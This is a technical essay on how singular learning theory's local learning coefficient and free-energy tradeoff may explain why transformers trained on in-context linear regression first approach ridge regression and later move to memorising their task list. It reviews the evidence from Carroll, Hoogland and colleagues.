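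Here $\Delta\lambda$ is the LLC of the complex solution minus that of the simple one, and $\Delta L$ is the loss of the simple solution minus that of the complex one. Both are positive. These log-odds are positive when the simple solution has higher posterior probability than the complex one.

Each doubling of $n$ adds the same amount, $\Delta\lambda \log 2$, to the simple solution's side, but it doubles the loss term on the other side. However small the loss gap is, the loss term must eventually win. If the lower-order terms cancel, the preference changes when

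$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

If the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 20, the ratio is 2,000, and solving the equation numerically gives a change at about $n = 19{,}800$.

| $n$ | Complexity term, $20\log n$ | Loss term, $0.01n$ | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 152 | 20 | +132 |
| 5,000 | 170 | 50 | +120 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 216 | 500 | −284 |

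At $n = 5{,}000$, the simple solution is more probable by a factor of $e^{120}$, even though its loss is higher. At $n = 50{,}000$, the complex solution is more probable by a factor of $e^{284}$. The odds shift abruptly, from several thousand to one for the simple solution a thousand samples before the switching point to several thousand to one against it a thousand samples after. This shift of the posterior between regions of a single model is called internal model selection.

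The switching point depends on the two gaps only through their ratio, so halving the loss gap or doubling the LLC gap moves it from 19,800 samples to about 42,600. It also varies by chance, because the formula uses the loss on the actual sample. If the difference between the two solutions' losses on a single data point has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total difference over 20,000 points has a standard deviation of about 14, which shifts the switching point by about 1,600 samples in either direction.

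More than two solutions can compete in the same way. A third solution that always predicts zero might have a loss 0.4 higher than the simple solution's and an LLC 40 lower. The posterior would then shift from it to the simple solution at about $n = 650$, long before the complex solution takes over. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a condition for such sequences. If the lower-order terms are equal, each switch must add more complexity per unit of loss saved than the one before. Here the ratios are 100 and then 2,000. If the first ratio were larger than the second, the posterior would skip the simple solution. So for ridge to appear, it must be simpler than dMMSE and also achieve a large drop in loss for little added complexity.

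### Low, intermediate and high task diversity

For transient ridge, the simple solution in the formula is ridge and the complex one is dMMSE. The loss gap shrinks as $M$ grows, because ridge becomes a better approximation to the optimal predictor. Carroll and colleagues expect the LLC of the dMMSE solution to rise with $M$, because the network must store more task vectors. They therefore predict three kinds of behaviour. The numbers in the last column are invented to illustrate the size of the effect.

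| Task diversity | Loss gap (ridge minus dMMSE) | LLC gap (dMMSE minus ridge) | Predicted course of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | large | negative | straight to dMMSE | gaps of 0.2 and −10: no switch |
| Intermediate | moderate | positive | ridge first, then dMMSE | gaps of 0.01 and 20: switch at 19,800 |
| High | very small | large and positive | ridge until the end of training | gaps of 0.0005 and 60: switch at 1.7 million |

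At low $M$, dMMSE has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the formula never favours ridge. With only one or two tasks to store, dMMSE may well be the simpler method, since ridge has to solve a new regression problem in every prompt.

At intermediate $M$, dMMSE still has the lower loss but now has the higher LLC. The model approaches ridge first, and the larger $M$ is, the later it moves away. At high $M$, the formula favours dMMSE only at a sample size that training may never reach. Carroll and colleagues expect the three kinds of behaviour to blend into each other, because the gaps in loss and LLC both change gradually.

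Ridge is always the simpler solution at intermediate $M$, and dMMSE always fits better, but the relative importance of these advantages changes with the amount of data.

The order of the two solutions was not a new prediction, because Panwar and colleagues had already reported the rise and fall of performance on new tasks. The claims about the gaps are more testable. Anyone can compute the loss gap by evaluating the two ideal predictors, but nobody knows how to calculate either solution's LLC from theory, so Carroll and colleagues had to estimate it from trained networks. The expected rise in the LLC with $M$ comes from the informal argument about storage. Carroll and colleagues also treat the ridge solution's LLC as fixed, although it can vary with $M$.

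### What the formula assumes

The formula applies only if both solutions are local minima of the same population loss. Each must have a ball around it in which no point has lower loss and no equally good point has a lower LLC. Ridge may fail this condition at intermediate $M$. If the loss slopes gently down all the way from ridge to dMMSE, ridge isn't the lowest point in any ball around it and has no LLC of its own. The posterior could then drift gradually towards dMMSE instead of jumping.

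Carroll and colleagues use the networks trained with many tasks as examples of the ridge solution, because those are the networks that end training at that solution. They concede that the parameters a network converges to may not be the ones that influence its development.

A more technical requirement is relatively finite variance, which implies, among other things, that all the best parameters in a region make the same predictions. Lau and colleagues note that the requirement holds automatically when the model can represent the true data distribution exactly. But ridge is never the exact optimum when $M$ is finite, so for ridge the condition remains an assumption.

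The switching equation also assumes that the lower-order terms cancel. In the worked example, the simple solution's lead peaks at 132, at $n = 2{,}000$. If the lower-order terms favoured the complex solution by more than that, the simple solution would never lead. A difference that large is easy to imagine. Multiplying a solution's curvature by 100 along one quadratic direction leaves its LLC unchanged but adds $\tfrac12\log 100 \approx 2.3$ to its free energy. Sixty such directions would add 138, and the transformers here have 2.65 million parameters.

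Chen and colleagues include an estimate of the constant terms in their calculations. They use a Gaussian prior, which penalises solutions with large parameters. For one pair of solutions in their small autoencoders, the estimate moves the predicted switch from 327 samples to 380. Carroll and colleagues have no comparable estimate for their transformers and acknowledge that the neglected terms could matter, especially when $n$ is small. It is also unclear what would correspond to the prior in their experiments, since they trained without weight decay.

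Even with the constants included, the formula is exact only in the limit of large $n$. At a finite $n$, the LLC can be the wrong exponent, for the same reason that an estimate at a small $n\beta$ can differ from the true LLC. Chen and colleagues describe this as a tension in the whole approach, because a switch happens at a particular sample size while the formula describes a limit. They think it may take experiments to settle whether the formula is accurate at that sample size.

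The predicted switch also depends on the scale of the loss. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.125, the negative log-likelihood of a 16-pair sequence is 64 times its average squared error, plus a constant. A gap of 0.01 in the regression loss is then a gap of 0.64 per sequence in the formula. The LLC stays the same, so the predicted switch comes much earlier.

### From Bayesian inference to Adam

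The largest assumption is that training steps can stand in for samples. The comparison is natural in one respect, because each step in Carroll and colleagues' experiments uses new sequences, so a network at a later checkpoint has seen more data.

But the theorem is about a posterior distribution, while Adam produces a single path through parameter space. Both the posterior and the trained network depend on which data have arrived, but the order of the data and the learning rate affect only the trained network. Volume affects the posterior directly, because the posterior adds up the weight of every parameter setting in a region. Adam uses only gradients computed along its path, so the volume around that path doesn't directly affect its updates.

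Adam must also move through the space between solutions, whereas the posterior can shift its probability between distant regions without crossing that space. Chen and colleagues therefore say that transitions in the posterior and transitions in training have no necessary relation. A switch in the posterior may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. In one case from their autoencoders, the posterior clearly switched between two solutions, but none of the training runs did.

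Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, raised the gap in a comment on a critique of singular learning theory. He was largely defending the theory, which he thinks satisfactorily explains generalisation in Bayesian learning. But he noted that people usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent to find a single good parameter setting, so the theory is about a different question from the one many of them are asking.

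Researchers who use the theory agree that the gap exists. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Carroll and colleagues' paper, told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the move from Bayesian learning to gradient descent is "not a theoretically justified step" in any rigorous sense. He added that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems. He thinks one can still assume some similarity between the two learning processes, derive a prediction and check whether it holds. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) do this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They treat the optimiser as an idealised Bayesian learner, then test the resulting predictions on networks trained in the usual way.

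Carroll and colleagues answer the objection with a conjecture. They suggest that a principle of "dynamic internal model selection" governs training, and that it depends mainly on the loss and the LLC. Degeneracy would shape the loss landscape, which would in turn influence the optimiser's path. They draw on the study of nonlinear dynamical systems, where the degeneracy of a landscape's critical points is known to affect how a system moves through it. They describe the principle as "as-yet-unknown", so there is no equation that relates training steps to $n$ or accounts for the learning rate.

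Chen and colleagues propose a more definite link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between the same two solutions at some sample size. This leaves the timing open, but a single training transition with no Bayesian counterpart would contradict it.

Researchers have shown that gradient descent moves from simple to complex solutions in deep linear networks and a few other models, which gives some independent support for the order of events. However, each result uses its own definition of complexity, and none shows that the LLC is the right measure for a transformer. The conjecture seems a reasonable guide to which quantities to measure, but it supports only a qualitative claim about order and is too imprecise to predict when a network should leave ridge.

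### When complexity falls

The same formula also allows the posterior to move from a complex solution to a simpler one. Suppose two solutions have equal loss and their LLCs differ by 20. The loss term disappears from the log-odds, leaving $20\log n$ in favour of the simpler solution. This advantage grows with $n$, so the posterior ends at the simpler solution, but it can start at the complex one if the lower-order terms favour it. If they favour it by 150, the posterior switches when $20\log n = 150$, at about $n = 1{,}800$, and the LLC falls.

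Lee and colleagues call a switch to lower loss and higher complexity "Type-A", and a fall in complexity at equal loss "Type-B". Carroll and colleagues say their tradeoff covers only Type-A. They mention grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later generalises, as a possible case of Type-B.

Lower-order terms can also make the preferred solution change twice. If the gaps are still 0.01 and 20 but these terms favour the complex solution by 100, the complex solution leads at first, the simple one overtakes it at about $n = 160$, and the complex one leads again from about $n = 8{,}000$. The formula may well be inaccurate at a sample size as small as 160, but the example shows that the terms the simple argument leaves out can change which solution comes first.

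Hoogland and colleagues note that a sequence of rising complexity is "not the only possible dynamic". The formula implies that the simpler solution comes first when it also has the higher loss and the lower-order terms nearly cancel. For ridge and dMMSE at intermediate $M$, the ideal predictors meet the loss condition, but the LLCs must be estimated and nobody has measured the lower-order terms.

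## How does the coefficient change over training when tasks never repeat?

A regression transformer that gets a new Gaussian task in every sequence has no fixed set of tasks to memorise. Ridge regression is the optimal predictor on its training distribution, so the network can approach ridge, but training does not then push it towards dMMSE. Its LLC curve is a useful baseline for networks trained on a finite number of tasks $M$, because a move from ridge to dMMSE cannot explain any rise or fall in it.

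Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe such an experiment in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper. Their transformer has two layers and 51,717 parameters, about a fiftieth of the number in Carroll and colleagues' main networks. The tasks have $D = 4$, each sequence has $K = 8$ pairs, and the noise variance is 0.125. Training ran for 500,000 steps of Adam with 256 sequences per step, covering 128 million different tasks. They used no weight decay, and the learning rate rose linearly for the first half of training and fell in the second. They repeated the run with five random seeds, varying the initial parameters and the order of the data, and used 190 checkpoints to track the LLC.

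### Five stages

Hoogland and colleagues divide training into five stages, LR1 to LR5, where LR stands for linear regression.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | to predict from the average task |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | to use the examples in the sequence |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | to do better on typical inputs, at the expense of very large ones |
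| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | more of the same |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | little that is new |

In LR1, the network learns to predict zero regardless of the examples. The average task is zero, so this is the best prediction for a network that can't yet use the examples. Predicting zero has an expected loss of 4.125, of which 4 comes from the unknown task and 0.125 from the noise. Just after the stage ends, the network's average squared prediction reaches a minimum of about 0.1.

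With a finite list of tasks, the average task is usually not exactly zero. Hoogland and colleagues trained further networks with between $2^4$ and $2^{20}$ tasks to see which prediction they approach first. Each came closer to the prediction from its own average task than to zero. These networks had a higher maximum learning rate and, by mistake, lacked one of the matrices in each attention layer, so the comparison is not exact. But the result suggests that networks with finite $M$ start the same way and learn something about their own task list very early.

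Most of the learning happens in LR2, when the network begins to do regression from the examples. Early in that stage, the network gets better at the first few positions and temporarily worse at the later ones. At about step 23,000, the drop in loss between the fourth and eighth positions levels off, while the drop over the first four positions keeps growing until the end of training.

The changes in LR3 and LR4 are harder to see in the loss, so Hoogland and colleagues tested the network on inputs of unusual size. Between about 75,000 and 130,000 steps, it got worse on inputs with more than about three times the variance of the training inputs. When they changed the size of the task vectors instead, the network kept improving. It was therefore specialising in the range of inputs it normally sees rather than memorising tasks, which never repeat here. The loss fell in all five stages, without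 the rise that marks a move towards dMMSE.

Some changes in the LLC are better established than others. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates with different random seeds for the sampler, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training. If the errors at two checkpoints are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 6. The rise in LR5 is well within that range, so it is safest to treat the curve as flat there. The fall in LR4 is about seven times as large as the noise, but the fall in LR3 is only about twice as large. The better evidence for LR3 is that the same five stages appeared in all five training runs.

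### From a curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues put a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve is flat or nearly flat, rather than defining the stages by what the network could do. The idea comes from internal model selection, where the LLC changes only when the posterior moves to a new solution. They expected the changes in a real network to be more gradual but still separated by brief pauses.

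Neighbouring estimates are too noisy to give a usable slope, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them with a Gaussian process. They then calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step and looked for points where the slope was zero.

The boundaries at 40,000 and 320,000 steps are easy to find because the curve has a peak at the first and a trough at the second, where its slope must pass through zero. The curve rises on both sides of the 1,000-step boundary and falls on both sides of the 126,000-step boundary. Its slope gets small at these two points but need not reach zero. Hoogland and colleagues therefore set a tolerance below which a slope counts as flat. They also required the curve to be flatter at a boundary than at nearby steps, so that one flat stretch would not produce several boundaries in a row.

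The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and the logarithmic time scale. The logarithmic scale does not move peaks or troughs, but it affects which slopes count as nearly flat. A slope of 0.001 per step becomes a slope of 1 on the logarithmic scale at step 1,000, and 100 at step 100,000. With a looser tolerance, Hoogland and colleagues found four more candidate boundaries, at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps, which would make nine stages instead of five.

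The number of stages therefore depends partly on convention, but the general shape of the curve depends on it much less. The estimate rises by about 170 in the first 40,000 steps, then falls by about a third of that amount over the next 280,000.

### Does ordinary curvature show the same thing?

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a more familiar way to describe a loss landscape. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. If these two numbers changed in step with the LLC, there would be little reason to use the LLC, which is more complicated.

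Hoogland and colleagues estimated both Hessian measures throughout training, using a batch of 1,024 samples, and found that the measures did not consistently follow the LLC. Curvature and the LLC rise together in the first part of LR2. From about step 20,000, curvature falls while the LLC keeps rising for another 20,000 steps. Both fall in the first part of LR3, but at about step 120,000 curvature starts to rise again while the LLC keeps falling. The Hessian measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries, presumably the one at 126,000 steps.

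Hoogland and colleagues' explanation is that the trace and the top eigenvalue depend mostly on the few steepest directions, while the LLC depends heavily on the many directions in which the loss hardly changes. Calculating the full Hessian would be impractical for large networks, since even for this small one it has about 2.7 billion entries.

The comparison assumes that the LLC boundaries are the right ones to look for. The turn in curvature at about 20,000 steps is close to one of the extra candidates, at 23,000, and to the point where the network stops gaining at later positions. So the Hessian measures seem to detect a real change there, one that the LLC procedure leaves out at its usual tolerance. The boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are also clear from the loss curve alone.

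The comparison is more useful as a check on the LLC estimates. The pull towards the checkpoint makes them partly sensitive to curvature, so the whole curve could just reflect how steep the landscape is. The steepest directions can't explain the curve, since their curvature moves the opposite way for long periods. The comparison is much weaker evidence about moderately steep directions, which have little effect on the trace or the top eigenvalue.

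### Weights that collapse to zero

The fall in the LLC during LR3 and LR4 coincides with a change inside the network. At several points, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which rescales a list of internal values to have mean zero and variance one. It then multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In this network the list has 64 values, and the last normalisation comes just before the output. If $z_i$ is the rescaled value at coordinate $i$, the prediction is

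$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} u_i\,(\gamma_i z_i + \beta_i) + b,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the normalisation weight and bias, and $u_i$ and $b$ belong to the output layer.

During LR3, many of the output weights and the normalisation weights before the output shrink rapidly to zero. The network then takes its prediction from a few of the 64 coordinates. In LR4, the collapse spreads to earlier normalisation layers, particularly the one before the first attention layer, though it affects a smaller share of the weights there. Weight decay cannot be the cause, since Hoogland and colleagues used none.

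When a network stops using a coordinate, the parameters that supplied it may no longer matter. For example, a unit might add $a\,\phi(x, v)$ to the prediction, where $v$ stands for ten earlier weights. While the network uses this unit, changing $a$ or any of the ten weights can raise the loss, and together they can contribute up to 11/2 to the LLC. If the best value of $a$ becomes zero, the ten weights can vary freely and only $a$ contributes, adding 1/2. Nine such units could account for a fall of about 45.

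Hoogland and colleagues' argument begins with the output layer. When $\gamma_i$ is zero, $u_i$ and $\beta_i$ affect the prediction only through their product, and if $\beta_i$ is also zero, $u_i$ can take any value. But this does not lower the true LLC if the rest of the network stays fixed, because moving $\gamma_i$ away from zero would still change the prediction, and $\gamma_i$ and $u_i$ already acted on $z_i$ only through their product before the collapse. Any drop in the true LLC probably comes mostly from earlier weights, as in the example with $a$ and $v$.

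Other parts of the network also become simpler. The embedding matrix, which converts each input or label into internal values, starts with five directions, four for $x$ and one for $y$. During the second half of LR2, one of these directions shrinks. If it vanished and the next step were a linear map with 64 outputs, 64 parameters would become irrelevant and the LLC would fall by 32. But the weak direction still accounts for 2.9% of the variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others. The LLC is still rising at this point, but its rise begins to slow. Some attention heads, which move information between positions, also come to attend to the same positions whatever the input, which could make more parameters irrelevant.

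All of these calculations require weights or directions that are exactly zero, but many in the trained network are only small. Nobody has a rule for how small a weight must be before it counts as unused, and layer normalisation sits between the linear maps that the simple calculations treat as adjacent. Hoogland and colleagues therefore say only that the collapse may explain part of the fall. They were also cautious about the wider claim in the published version, where they replaced "Drives" in the title with "and" and claimed only "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development in the abstract. That wording is fair, because the results show two things changing at the same time.

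### Lower loss and lower complexity together

In the first two stages, the loss falls and the LLC rises, as the free-energy formula predicts. In the next two stages, the loss and the LLC both fall, which does not fit this pattern.

An earlier draft by Hoogland and colleagues classed LR3 and LR4 as Type-B changes, in which complexity falls while loss stays nearly equal. The two stages together do account for less than 5% of the total fall in loss, but this label doesn't explain why the simpler solution comes later. At $n = 1{,}000$, the figures for LR4 would give the later solution an advantage of 50 from its lower loss and about 305 from its lower LLC. Both terms also favour it at every larger $n$, so the main part of the formula doesn't explain why the network spends time at the earlier solution.

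Lower-order terms could in principle favour the earlier solution for a while. It is also possible that gradient descent, unlike the posterior, can only reach the simpler solution through the more complex one, for example because the network has to learn regression across many coordinates before it can discard most of them. Hoogland and colleagues say that no existing theory accounts for these falls in the LLC, and neither of these suggestions is such a theory.

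A fall in the estimated LLC therefore doesn't by itself show that a network with finite $M$ has switched to a simpler predictor. A similar collapse could happen while a network is moving from ridge to dMMSE. It would lower the estimate while storing individual tasks raised it, so the measured rise would be smaller than the true increase due to storing them. The size of this effect can't be inferred from the small network, which had fewer dimensions, shorter sequences and a different learning-rate schedule.

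## How does the coefficient change while ridge regression rises and fades?

Carroll and colleagues' main test compares LLC estimates for networks only after training has finished, and an appendix follows the estimate through each training run. The comparison fits their account of transient ridge fairly well, but the curves over training fit it clearly at only some values of $M$.

### Finished networks as stand-ins

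The free-energy argument requires the loss and the LLC of both solutions at each task diversity. The losses are easy to get. Carroll and colleagues evaluated the two ideal predictors on each training distribution and found, as expected, that the gap between them shrinks as $M$ grows. We can calculate part of this gap by hand. Before seeing any examples, dMMSE predicts from the average of the $M$ tasks, and its expected advantage over ridge is $8/M$, or 0.5 with 16 tasks and 0.0625 with 128. Later in the sequence, dMMSE gains by inferring which of the $M$ tasks generated the examples, which takes more examples when $M$ is larger. The trained networks reach roughly the same losses as the predictors they resemble.

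Estimating the LLCs of the dMMSE and ridge solutions requires actual transformer parameters. Twelve of the 24 networks, those with $M$ from 1 to 128, end training near dMMSE, so Carroll and colleagues used each one to represent the dMMSE solution for its own list of tasks. They used the network trained with unlimited tasks to represent ridge at every $M$. The sampler settings were the same for all of these networks.

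The estimated coefficient for dMMSE starts below the ridge value at small $M$ and rises as tasks are added. It crosses the ridge value at about the task diversities where transience first appears. At $M = 6$ and $M = 8$, performance on new tasks improves partway and then worsens, and the full rise and fall first appears at $M = 16$.

| What the account needs | What the finished networks show |
|---|---|
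| The loss gap shrinks as $M$ grows | It does |
| At low $M$, dMMSE has the lower LLC | It does |
| At intermediate $M$, dMMSE has the higher LLC | It does |
| The LLC of dMMSE keeps rising with $M$ | It rises up to about $M = 32$, then levels off |
| At high $M$, dMMSE has a much higher LLC | Unknown, because no network ends at dMMSE |

The crossing is the most informative of these results because the account needs dMMSE's coefficient to cross ridge's near the value of $M$ where transience starts, whereas a quantity that grows with $M$ might cross a fixed line anywhere. If dMMSE had stayed simpler than ridge up to 100 tasks, for example, the formula would not have explained why the networks with 16 to 64 tasks approached ridge.

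The match is approximate, though, because Carroll and colleagues trained only three networks between $M = 6$ and $M = 16$, and transience sets in gradually over that range. The sampler had also not fully settled at the final checkpoints of some low-$M$ networks, which makes it less certain where the lines cross.

### The plateau above 32 tasks

Carroll and colleagues did not expect the LLC of dMMSE to level off. They suggest that the networks may approximate dMMSE only incompletely by the end of training. A network that stores its tasks crudely, or relies partly on a general method, could be simpler than a faithful implementation, and its LLC would then be lower than that of the real dMMSE solution.

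The estimator's scale may also contribute. The sampler ran at $n\beta = 30$, so the estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss. If scrambling every stored task raised the loss by at most 1, the stored tasks could add at most 30 to the estimate, whether there were 32 or 128 of them. But if each of the eight numbers in a task vector counted as a full parameter, every task would add 4 to the true LLC, giving 128 at $M = 32$ and 512 at $M = 128$. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an estimate could level off while the true LLC kept rising.

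The plateau is consistent with the account, since the formula requires only that the LLC estimate for dMMSE stay above the ridge value. But it removes one of the two reasons for a later switch at higher $M$, a growing LLC gap. The critical time rises from 3,180 steps at $M = 32$ to 14,700 at $M = 128$. If the LLC gap really is constant over this range, then under the formula the whole delay must come from the shrinking loss gap.

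### One ridge value for every task list

The ridge value comes from a network that never trained on a fixed list of tasks. In describing their sampling procedure, Carroll and colleagues give the batch size, 1,024 sequences, but not the task distribution. They probably measured each network on its own kind of training data, because a network near dMMSE is far from a minimum of the loss on new Gaussian tasks. If so, the ridge value describes the loss landscape for unlimited tasks.

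The free-energy formula compares two solutions under the same loss. A network trained on 64 tasks has a different loss landscape, so the relevant LLC is that of ridge-like parameters under the loss on those 64 tasks.

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a model has already identified the task vector $\mathbf{t}$ and only has to multiply it by an $8 \times 8$ matrix $W$ before predicting. Its excess loss is the average of $\lVert (W - I)\mathbf{t} \rVert^2$, which is zero when $W$ is the identity matrix. With Gaussian tasks, all 64 entries of $W$ matter and the LLC is 32. With the same parameters but only four training tasks, the loss depends only on how $W$ acts on the four directions they span, so 32 combinations of entries matter and the LLC is 16.

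In this example, the difference disappears once eight or more tasks span all the directions. A transformer is nonlinear and can respond to finer details of the task list, so we have no reason to expect such a sharp cutoff. If ridge-like parameters have a lower LLC on a short list than on unlimited tasks, the true crossing lies at a smaller $M$ than Carroll and colleagues found.

Ridge-like parameters may also not be a local minimum of the finite-$M$ loss. The comparison at intermediate $M$ would then lack one of its two terms.

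At high $M$, the final estimates approach the value for unlimited tasks. If each network was measured on its own list of tasks, this suggests that the choice of data makes little difference there. The networks with 16 to 128 tasks cannot be checked this way, because none of them ends at ridge. One could instead start the sampler from the final parameters of the unlimited-task network and compute the loss on a list of 64 tasks. This would need no new training, but the result would be hard to interpret if the chain drifted towards lower loss.

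### Following the estimate through training

Carroll and colleagues also applied the estimator to checkpoints from every run, as Hoogland and colleagues had done for unlimited tasks. This took about one hour per run on Google's machine-learning chips, compared with three to four hours for training.

Except at very small $M$, the curves have roughly the same shape as the unlimited-task curve. The estimate levels off for a while early in training, perhaps while the network predicts without using the examples. Later it falls in all the runs, roughly in parallel. At high $M$, the curves stay close to the unlimited-task curve for the rest of training, as expected of networks that remain at ridge.

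At intermediate $M$, the account predicts that the estimate will rise above the unlimited-task curve as the network moves away from ridge regression, and then stay above it. The critical time is a reasonable place to look for the start of this rise, because the loss on new tasks is lowest then.

At some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the estimate spikes around the critical time. Carroll and colleagues interpret this spike as a move from a simple early version of ridge to a more complex early version of dMMSE. The spike is the most direct evidence for their account because it occurs within a single run and close to the change in behaviour.

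The tradeoff between loss and complexity explains why a spike rises but not why it then falls. The fall could be the late one that all the runs share. Suppose that storing tasks adds 40 to the estimate soon after the critical time and the shared fall later removes 60. The curve would look like a spike, rising by 40 and then finishing 20 below its starting level, but it would still end 40 above the unlimited-task curve. The height above that curve is therefore a better guide to the effect of storing tasks than the spike's shape. This comparison still assumes that the shared fall has the same size and timing in both networks.

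The rise could also be partly an artefact of measuring away from a minimum. If the network is still moving towards dMMSE at the critical time, its estimate may be too low, by about 3 if the sampler reaches a loss 0.1 lower. This bias would shrink as the network settled near dMMSE, so the estimate would rise even if the LLC stayed the same. The bias alone is unlikely to produce a large spike, but it might produce a small one.

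At the larger intermediate values of $M$, the spikes are weaker or absent. In these curves, Carroll and colleagues see "no clear sign" of a transition from a simpler solution to a more complex one. However, the estimates stay somewhat higher than those for unlimited tasks through the end of training.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the shared fall hides the transition. Critical times get later as $M$ grows, and at these values they come near the start of the fall or during it. The fall could then partly cancel the rise caused by storing tasks. It may have the same source as the fall that Hoogland and colleagues linked to collapsing weights, but Carroll and colleagues infer this from the similarity of the curves and networks.

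This explanation is plausible, but the curves at these values of $M$ still give the account little support. In the behavioural results, the detour towards ridge becomes more pronounced as $M$ increases towards the threshold, yet the rise in the LLC becomes harder to see. Carroll and colleagues propose finding a way to prevent the collapse and then tracking the estimate again. A clear rise near the critical time in those runs would be much better evidence than the present curves.

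The higher final estimates are consistent with the account, but they add little to the main test, which already compares finished networks. They show that the networks end up more complex than the one trained on unlimited tasks, but not when the extra complexity arose. The account is correct only if it arose as the network moved away from ridge regression.

### Which solutions govern training?

The two kinds of evidence correspond to two ideas about which parameters matter. In their main text, Carroll and colleagues assume that the solutions networks converge to also shape the paths of other networks during training. A ridge solution like those the high-$M$ networks converge to would influence an intermediate-$M$ network before that network moved on to its own dMMSE solution. Under this assumption, the losses and LLCs of fully trained networks are the right quantities to put in the formula.

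Another possibility, raised in the appendix, is that a network keeps changing internally after its outputs first resemble ridge. A different set of parameters that also behaves like ridge might therefore govern the period when ridge emerges, and the network might move to its final parameters only afterwards.

The LLC can change a good deal while behaviour hardly changes. In Hoogland and colleagues' unlimited-task network, the estimated LLC fell by about a third after its peak, while predictions on typical inputs changed little.

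Suppose, for illustration, that ridge has an LLC of 170 when it first appears and 115 at the end of training, and that dMMSE ends at 140. At the end of training, dMMSE would be the more complex solution by 25. But an intermediate-$M$ network leaves ridge early in training, when ridge's LLC is still 170. If dMMSE's LLC were already 140 then, dMMSE would have both the lower LLC and the lower loss. The formula would favour it at every sample size and could not explain why the network learns ridge first. The account holds only if dMMSE's LLC is above 170 early in training. That may well be true, because the LLC falls late in training in all the runs, but the final values cannot establish it.

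Nobody knows how to find the intermediate parameters. At a checkpoint saved near the critical time, the network may be passing by a solution without reaching it, so the checkpoint's estimate need not equal that solution's LLC. Carroll and colleagues therefore track the estimate over training, assuming that the curve will show some trace of any move between solutions of different complexity.

Neither version is clearly better. If the final parameters govern training, the crossing of the two LLCs near the start of transience is strong evidence, but the weak spikes at larger $M$ fit poorly. If intermediate parameters govern it, the spikes at smaller $M$ become the main evidence, and the crossing counts only insofar as the late fall leaves the order of the two LLCs unchanged. The second version is harder to contradict, because one can explain an unexpected curve by supposing the governing parameters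 were elsewhere. The best reason to take the account seriously is that both methods point the same way at the smaller intermediate values of $M$.

### Three more architectures, one seed

Carroll and colleagues repeated the analysis on three smaller transformers. All four architectures have two layers but differ in width (the number of internal values at each position) and in the number of attention heads.

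| Architecture | Attention heads | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 4 | 512 |
| Medium | 4 | 256 |
| Small | 4 | 128 |
| Small, one head | 1 | 128 |

Weight matrices grow with the square of the width, so the small networks have only about a sixteenth as many weights as the main ones. The final losses and LLC estimates follow a similar pattern in all four. The curves over training are also mostly similar, with what Carroll and colleagues call subtle differences. They think architecture may affect how the complexity develops.

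This makes it unlikely that the end-of-training pattern is peculiar to one network size. It helps less with the curves at larger $M$, where the results from the main networks are already unclear. It also covers only a narrow range of designs, since every network has two layers.

The larger gap is that the main results come from one training seed. The networks share initial parameters, which helps in comparing values of $M$ because differences between the curves cannot come from different starting points. But a feature that recurs across the curves may be specific to that starting point. The networks' training data is also linked, because the task lists are nested. An unusual task among the first 16, for instance, would be in the training data of every network from $M = 16$ up to the largest finite $M$.

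The smaller architectures provide some check on this, because changing the width forces a different set of initial parameters. But it also changes the network, so these runs cannot show how much the curves vary from run to run. Using five seeds, the number Hoogland and colleagues used for unlimited tasks, at, say, $M = 32$ and $M = 128$ would show whether the spike reliably appears at $M = 32$ and fades at $M = 128$.

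### Work since 2025

As of late 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the LLC measurements for transient ridge. The closest later work either uses the LLC on a different problem or studies a similar problem without it.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tracks LLC estimates during grokking. The estimates follow the onset of generalisation, and their course varies across training settings with the severity of grokking. The paper also derives exact LLC formulas for shallow quadratic networks, a simple type of nonlinear network. The ridge and dMMSE solutions lack such exact values. But grokking moves from memorising to generalising, the opposite direction from transient ridge, so these results support the method more than they support Carroll and colleagues' explanation.

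In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) study a network with a single linear attention head, which is simple enough to solve exactly. They derive how its parameters change during training and relate the emergence of memorisation and generalisation to the curvature of the loss. They also calculate a free energy that predicts the errors the network reaches after long training. Carroll and colleagues' conjecture lacks this kind of link between training and free energy. However, Bai and Huang's result applies to a far simpler model, and their analysis uses curvature, which can change without the LLC changing.

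Turnbull and Simon question whether ridge is a separate solution. In their theory, a network is always learning the memorising predictor, starting with its low-degree part, which is close to ridge. On this view, a network that generalises partway through training has not finished learning to memorise. They argue that transformers follow the same pattern.

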